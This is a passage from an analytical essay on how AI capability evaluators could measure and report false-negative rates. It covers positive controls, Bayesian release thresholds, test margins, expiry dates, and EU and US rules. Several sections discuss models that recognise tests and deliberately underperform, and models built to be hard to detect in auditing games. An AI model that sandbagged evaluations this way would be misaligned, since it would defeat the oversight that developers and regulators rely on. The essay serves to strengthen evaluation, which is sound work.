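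Controls built for the purpose can also be too hard to detect. In the auditing game, one team was trying to fool the other, and Taylor and colleagues say this may produce models that are harder to detect than ones that arise by accident. A β measured on locked models may therefore be too low or too high, and an evaluator can't correct it with a standard factor.

Locked models also test for only some causes of misses. They show whether a method can find what a better prompt would have found, but Greenblatt and colleagues caution that they may be weak evidence of what a model could do with added tools or further training. Most of these experiments also use multiple-choice questions or short problems. A procedure could detect the capability in every locked model on such a test and still miss the ability to carry out a 20-hour network attack because the procedure's token budget is too small.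 To measure that kind of miss, an evaluator needs controls that can do long tasks, such as the models that completed AISI's attack.

### Do evaluations establish only lower bounds?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of good controls. A model that exploits a flaw in a computer system is clearly able to, so a success sets a lower bound on the model's capability. A failure sets no upper bound, they say, because evaluators lack a principled way to tell whether they have brought out the model's best performance. Better software, further training or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a task might also pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. They conclude that more thorough testing can't solve the problem as long as evaluators judge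 capabilities only by behaviour.

One could reply that laboratories have the same problem and still learn from negative results. A microbiologist can't prove that a method detects every living cell. But if the method has found *Salmonella* in 98 of 100 contaminated portions, a negative result on the next portion is informative. Likewise, an evaluator whose procedure has found a capability in comparable models has evidence that it would find the capability in this one if this one had it.

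The strength of that evidence depends on β. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have a capability, and the procedure gives no false positives. If β is 10%, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If the evaluator has tested only five controls, all successfully, β could be as high as 45%, and the probability after a negative result could still be 31%.

This answers the claim that a failure is weak evidence, but only for capabilities that someone knows how to elicit. Every natural control is on the list because some method elicited it, so the measured β is the miss rate relative to the best elicitation found so far. The controls won't include any capability that no current method can elicit.

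That limit matters less for misuse, because evaluators only need to outdo the people who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state. They add that someone who steals the model's weights is in nearly the same position as the evaluator. This argument is much weaker for harm that a model might cause on its own.

The reply also requires evaluators to measure and publish β. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a capability, but almost none report how often their procedure detects it. Without that rate, Kaur writes, a negative result "cannot be weighed at all". A developer could report the rate in one sentence: "On 12 reference models from separate base models, our procedure detected the capability in 11." A reader could then calculate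 an upper bound of 34% on β.

Kaur wants developers to also report how often the procedure gives a positive result on acceptable models. Suppose it gives one for 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five independent negative results would then be weaker evidence of safety than a single negative from a procedure that gives a positive result for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A multiple-choice biology test that nearly every current model passes could have this high rate of positives on acceptable models. Kaur warns that if a model recognises the test and underperforms, the success rate on the reference models will make the procedure look better than it is.

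### A capability that no model has shown

The reply requires at least one comparable model that has the capability. OpenAI has had one for its Critical level in cybersecurity since September 2026, when it declared that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI could now give Astra the same tests it used to place GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. If the tests did not detect the capability in Astra, Sol's negative result would be very weak evidence that Sol lacks it. If they did detect it, that evidence would be somewhat stronger, although one success out of one leaves an upper bound of 95% on β.

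Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers help with novel biological or chemical weapons. No model known to have this capability is available as a control, and Anthropic has placed every model discussed here below the threshold. To make a control, a developer would have to build a model with the dangerous capability, which the evaluation is supposed to guard against, and the developer might not know how.

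Evaluators also run out of examples for fine-tuning at the same point. Training on correct answers was the most reliable method in the 2024 study, but the study warns that it may fail when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. Barnett and Thiergart similarly object that evaluators can't train on examples they don't have. For an ability beyond any human's, evaluators would therefore lose both one of their best elicitation methods and the controls for checking it.

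An evaluator could try to extrapolate from easier tasks. Suppose the procedure misses 5% of models that can do a day's laboratory planning, 10% of those that can do a week's and 25% of those that can do a month's. That trend would suggest a miss rate above 25% for models that can do longer tasks. A flat 5% at all three levels would be more encouraging, but longer tasks might need a tool or expertise that the evaluator hasn't thought to provide. Barnett and Thiergart make a related point in *Declare and Justify*, where they write that evaluators could earn confidence in their forecasts of future models by building a track record, but that there may be few generations of models before one is dangerous.

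Parts of the procedure can have a control even when the whole does not. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, where no report scored above 3 out of 10, Anthropic could add a plan for a harmless project of similar difficulty that a specialist laboratory has already completed, removing the names and results and not telling the graders. If the graders gave that plan a 3 as well, the other low scores would mean little. If they gave it a 9, Anthropic would know that the graders can recognise a feasible plan, but not whether the teams had got the best plan the model could produce.

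## What false-negative rate could an assessor demand?

Regulators accept miss rates from about 1% for HIV tests on donated blood to 20% for rapid COVID-19 tests, depending largely on what happens after a miss. An assessor of AI evaluators could reason the same way, starting from the decision a negative result is supposed to justify.

### Deriving the rate from the decision

Suppose a developer will release a model if an evaluation doesn't detect a dangerous capability, and will hold it back otherwise. Releasing a model that has the capability is L times as harmful as delaying one that lacks it. Before the test, the odds that the model has the capability are O, so a probability of 50% means O = 1 and 10% means O = 1/9.

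A model with the capability gets a negative result with probability β, and a model without it gets one with probability s. By Bayes' theorem, a negative result changes the odds to O × β/s. Releasing the model is the cheaper choice on average if these new odds, multiplied by L, come to 1 or less. The condition for clearing the model is therefore:

β/s ≤ 1/(L × O)

For example, suppose L = 100, the model has a 50% chance of having the capability before the test, the miss rate β is 5%, and there are no false positives. After a negative result, the chance is still 4.8%. Releasing the model then carries an expected loss equal to 4.8 delays, compared with 0.95 for holding it back, so a 5% miss rate is too high.

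Chemists have recommended this approach for their own tests. The 1998 article *Quantifying uncertainty in qualitative analysis* favours Bayes' theorem because it can combine separate items of evidence and accounts for both false positives and false negatives in a single figure.

Kaur reaches the same limit in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and calls 1/(L × O) the evidentiary threshold, τ. A clean result must shift the odds by at least that factor. In Kaur's example, a regulator with L = 100 and even odds has a τ of 1%. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at that threshold, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful output. For rates a tenth as high, the number is 9,204, and for rates a hundredth as high, 92,097.

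The 915-prompt test also shows why the assessor should look at s as well as the ratio. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass all 915 prompts about 0.01% of the time, and an acceptable model with a rate of 0.5% would pass them all about 1% of the time. The ratio is 1%, as required, but the test would fail 99% of the acceptable models. The cases below assume that s is close to 1, so β alone has to meet the limit.

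### Which demands could an evaluator meet?

The table gives the highest acceptable β in three cases and the number of positive controls (models known to have the capability) that an evaluator would need to show with 95% confidence that β is no higher than that.

| Case | Highest acceptable β | Controls needed, no misses | Controls needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, 10% prior | 9% | 32 | 51 |
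| L = 100, even odds | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| L = 10,000, even odds | 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

An evaluator could probably meet the first demand for some capabilities if the developer hid a different harmless skill in each of 32 copies of the new model. Running the tests would be affordable. With 59 attempts per copy, the evaluator would need at most 1,888 runs, which would cost about $19,000 at the roughly $10 that AISI paid on average for a long cyber run.

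At the same price, the runs for 299 copies would cost about $176,000, which a large developer could also afford. It is harder to make the hidden skills resemble a naturally occurring capability closely enough for the result to carry over. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they don't, and that the procedure would then miss half of natural capabilities. This adds 2.5 percentage points to β, so the evaluator can't get β down to 1% even by detecting all 299. Better evidence that the hidden skills are realistic would help more than extra copies.

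The third demand cannot be met. Nobody could make 30,000 meaningfully different controls, and even a one-in-1,000 chance that the controls were unrealistic would be ten times the 0.01% limit.

Evaluations that involve people are even harder to validate. If each control needed its own eight-week laboratory trial, running as few as 32 controls would be impractical. The evaluator could validate parts of the study, such as the grading, but could not measure the miss rate of the whole study.

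An assessor could ask for fewer controls by using the expected miss rate instead of the 95% upper bound. If every value of β from 0% to 100% is considered equally likely before testing, the expected rate after n controls without a miss is 1/(n + 2). Ten controls would then be enough for the 9% limit and 98 for the 1% limit. The expected rate suits a decision about average losses, but it depends on the starting assumption about β. The upper bound is safer when the developer chooses the controls.

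### Who sets the cost ratio and the prior?

Rearranged, the formula also gives the highest prior probability at which a negative result still justifies release. The next table lists these values, calculated with the 95% upper bound on β.

| Controls detected, with no misses | Upper bound on β | Highest prior, L = 100 | Highest prior, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test at all | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
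| 5 | 45% | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| 29 | 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 50% | 1% |

At L = 100, a developer who puts the prior below 1% can release the model without testing it. If the test misses none of ten controls, a negative result raises that limit only to 3.7%. With the numbers of controls available today, the outcome depends much more on the prior than on the test, so an assessor shouldn't leave the choice of prior to the developer alone.

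The developer also has a reason to choose a low L, because a delay hurts the developer, while a wrong clearance mostly harms other people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit limit sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders have trouble scrutinising an implicit limit. A developer can set L implicitly in the same way. If it sees even odds that a model is capable before testing, and releases the model after a test that could miss 26% of capable models, it is treating a wrong clearance as less than four times as bad as a delay.

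A rough calculation can at least make L explicit. Suppose a delay costs $100 million and a wrongly released model has a 10% chance of contributing to a disaster. L is 1 if the disaster would cost $1 billion, the amount of property damage above which a new Illinois law treats an incident as catastrophic. L is 100 if the disaster would cost $100 billion, and 10,000 if it would cost $10 trillion, as a severe pandemic might. A single L for all dangerous capabilities would therefore make little sense. A public body is better placed than a developer to judge how bad each disaster would be.

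Safeguards can lower L. If filters and monitoring would prevent 90% of the expected harm, L falls from 100 to 10, and the acceptable β at even odds rises from 1% to 10%. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work. Filters on a public service would also not prevent misuse by someone who had stolen a copy of the model.

To set the prior, the assessor could start with forecasts the developer made before testing. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks signatories that define risk tiers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a probability distribution and may draw on outside forecasts. A developer that had forecast a 40% chance of crossing a threshold by March would have trouble defending a 2% prior for a model finished in April. An early forecast also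 reduces the risk of counting the same evidence twice, once in the prior and again as the test result.

### Combining tests

Two tests that each miss 10% of capable models would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both tests miss is:

β² + ρβ(1 − β)

With β at 10%, the joint miss rate rises from 1% to 1.9% if the correlation is 0.1, to 3.7% if it is 0.3, and to 5.5% if it is 0.5.

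An evaluator who assumes that two tests miss independently needs far fewer controls. If each test detects the capability in all of 29 controls, the upper bound on each false-negative rate is 10%, and multiplying the two bounds gives 1%. Without the assumption, the evaluator has to treat the pair as one procedure and try it on 299 controls, with no misses, to reach the same bound. The 29 controls can't justify assuming independence, because without any misses the evaluator can't see whether the tests tend to miss the same models.

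The assessor therefore has to ask what could make both tests miss a capability the model has. A network attack run by software might fail because the token budget is too small, and a trial with human novices might fail because the novices ask poor questions. Those causes are largely unrelated. But if the model refuses to discuss the subject, or recognises tests and underperforms, both results will be negative for the same reason.

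Kaur argues more formally that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, every result depends on that strategy, and combining tests can't yield more information than the strategy lets through. For instance, if 2% of capable models recognise all such tests and underperform in them, β can't fall below 2% however many tests the evaluator adds. Meeting a 1% limit would then require a different kind of evidence, such as a method with its own measured miss rate that detects underperformance from the model's internal workings.

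Adding tests also increases false alarms. If two tests each clear 95% of acceptable models and their false alarms are independent, only about 90% of those models will pass both.

### Margins and expiry dates

Laboratories leave a safety margin by screening meat for drug residues at half the legal limit, and an AI evaluator could do something similar with task length. If the danger starts with attacks that would take a skilled person 20 hours, the evaluator could test for attacks that would take 10. A model capable of the longer attacks should succeed more often at the shorter ones, so the test is less likely to miss it by chance. The margin doesn't help if the evaluator has left out a tool that attacks of both lengths need. It also means holding back models that can carry out 10-hour attacks but not 20-hour ones.

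Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. An example framework from METR (2025) bases the size of the margin on the uncertainty. That is sensible, since a fixed twofold margin can be smaller than the measurement error. When AISI raised its token limit, for example, its estimate of the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete rose sevenfold.

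The evaluator should also measure the margin from the upper end of the confidence interval. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, was 11.3 hours, and the interval extended to 40 hours. A danger threshold of 80 hours would be about seven times the estimate but only twice the upper end.

Margins shrink as AI improves. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every T months, an M-fold margin lasts T × log₂(M) months. At roughly the recent pace, T is about four, so a twofold margin lasts four months, a fourfold margin eight months and an eightfold margin a year. The time runs from the date of the test, so a developer who tests a model in January and releases it in March has used half of a twofold margin by release.

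This calculation applies most directly when a developer uses an old result to clear a new model, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The doubling time describes progress from one model to the next, and a model with fixed weights may improve more slowly. It can still improve suddenly when someone writes better software for it, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Until someone measures how quickly elicitation typically improves for a fixed model, four months is a reasonable default for both new and unchanged models.

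An expiry date needs to be combined with events that end the result early. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points, which signatories may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power used when the model runs, or the tools available to it. An assessor could make a negative result lapse after four months or at the next trigger point, whichever came first. The code also requires companies to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, but an annual schedule would be too slow for test results, because task length would grow eightfold between reviews if it doubled every four months.

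### What standards and laws require

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate methods it has developed or modified, as extensively as the application demands. The laboratory must record the requirements, the performance it measured and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. It must validate the method again after any change that affects performance. Testing laboratories must also evaluate measurement uncertainty, or estimate it from theory or experience when a method doesn't allow a rigorous evaluation. A laboratory that states whether a sample meets a specification must document the decision rule it used and take account of that rule's risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a sample.

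The standard sets no maximum for those risks. Eurachem notes that accredited laboratories don't currently have to state uncertainty with qualitative results, and it takes no position in its guide on whether they should do so routinely. An assessor could therefore ask an AI evaluator for a validation record that includes β, but couldn't cite the standard to require β in every negative report.

The EU code's provisions on elicitation and external evaluation cover methods, access and expertise, but set no maximum false-negative rate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. According to the institute's companion summary, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must also have independent evaluators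 with relevant expertise and adequate access assess their models. That access can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

A developer can skip the external assessment if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one. The second exemption relies on an earlier negative result, so any capability the earlier evaluation missed could go unnoticed again. Before accepting this exemption, an assessor should ask for the earlier evaluation's false-negative rate (β) and expiry date.

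The code also allows companies to use methods below the state of the art if these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, its term for a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Neither the recital containing that word nor the requirement to justify risk criteria includes a number for it. A company could use the formula to provide one when justifying its criteria, by stating its L, its prior and the resulting β.

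Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor's report must describe the audit's methodology. The audit provisions in that text specify no error rate, so a developer could pass by following its own framework even if its evaluations missed half of all models with a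 dangerous capability.

The same text prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might have trouble using that exception if it claimed that a model lacked a capability while knowing that its procedure had failed on four of ten controls. A developer that had never tested any controls would find the exception easier to use, which gives developers an incentive not to test them.

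California's AB 1405 has a similar weakness. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law will have to register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires registered auditors to describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their protocols. Their reports must also disclose the audit's limitations, including important gaps in evidence or access. An auditor who claims a miss rate below 10% must therefore justify the figure, but the law doesn't require auditors to make any claim about accuracy. Because it covers audits of internal controls, the law may not apply to an organisation that only runs capability tests.

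A second California law, SB 813, gives assessors a better opportunity to demand a false-negative rate. It creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, and a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop the criteria for approving them. The agency could ask every applicant for the results of its positive controls without a change to the law.

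### A fixed limit or disclosure?

Some evaluators and regulators would prefer a fixed limit on β. Vaccaro and colleagues effectively set one at 5%, because they want uplift studies to have a 95% detection rate. Their 5% significance level gives an s of 95%, and together these values would justify clearance at L = 100 if the prior were below about 16%. But their detection rate accounts only for misses due to chance, so the β of the whole procedure would be higher if the participants used the model badly.

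A published limit on the false-negative rate would be easy to check and hard to relax quietly before a release. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined their thresholds with words such as "severe", and that several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A limit would also give developers a reason to build positive controls, which few will do if assessors accept a negative result just as readily without them.

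The argument for requiring developers to disclose the false-negative rate, without setting a limit on it, is that the limit would be spurious. An upper bound of 9% from 32 controls is valid only for models that resemble the controls. A developer who had to meet a 9% limit would be tempted to choose controls whose hidden skills were easy to find. Suppose a procedure detects every shallowly hidden skill but only half of the deeply hidden ones. It would pass with 32 shallow controls and almost certainly fail with 16 shallow and 16 deep ones, so the limit would reward the less honest study. For some capabilities, such as help with novel biological weapons, there are no controls, and any false-negative rate would be a guess.

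These objections are strong, but they apply to disclosure too, because a reader can't interpret "32 out of 32" without knowing how realistic the controls were. They are reasons for someone other than the developer to choose the controls. A sensible compromise would let evaluators publish any result with its β, but let developers use the result to justify a release only if β was within a limit calculated from a published L and prior. If a capability has no controls, the evaluator could still report the failed attempts. The developer would then have to justify the release another way, for instance by treating the model as if it had the capability and applying the corresponding safeguards.

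### What an assessor could require today

Kaur has drawn up a reporting template for negative results that includes the number of independent trials, the success rate on a positive control, and the L and prior behind the evidentiary threshold. It doesn't include an expiry date. Combining it with the other requirements discussed here gives a list that an assessor could use without waiting for a new law:

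- The threshold, stated as a task, a success rate and a named kind of actor, which the evaluator fixes before testing.
- The elicitation budget, including tokens per attempt, staff time, tools and any further training, with a comparison to what the actor could afford.
- The number of positive controls, who chose them, how many base models they came from and how many the whole procedure missed, along with the results for models that lacked the capability.
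- The number of independent attempts and successes, with refusals, cheating and broken runs listed separately.
- The upper bounds on the model's success rate and on β, adjusted for any attempts or controls that resemble one another.
- The margin between the level tested and the dangerous level, measured from the upper bound.
- An expiry date, and the events that would end the result sooner.

A negative report for an invented model could then read as follows:

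> On March 1, 2027, we tested this version of the model for the ability to complete a simulated network attack that would take a skilled person 10 hours, and did not detect it. The threshold was success in 5% of attempts by a small group with €10,000 to spend. We allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and two engineers spent four weeks improving the software and prompts. The model failed all 59 independent attempts, so its success rate under our procedure is below 5% (95% confidence). To check the procedure, an outside body hid harmless skills of similar difficulty in 32 copies of the model. We detected 31 of them, so the procedure could miss up to 14% of such skills (95% confidence). It gave no false alarms on 20 copies without a hidden skill. We did not test whether it would detect a model that recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms. If a wrong clearance is 100 times as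 harmful as an unnecessary delay, this result supports release only if the chance that the model had the capability was below about 6% before the test. The level of concern is a 20-hour attack, twice the length we tested. This result expires on July 1, 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

If no controls were available, the evaluator would replace the heading with "No successes observed" and the second paragraph with "We do not know how often our procedure misses this capability."
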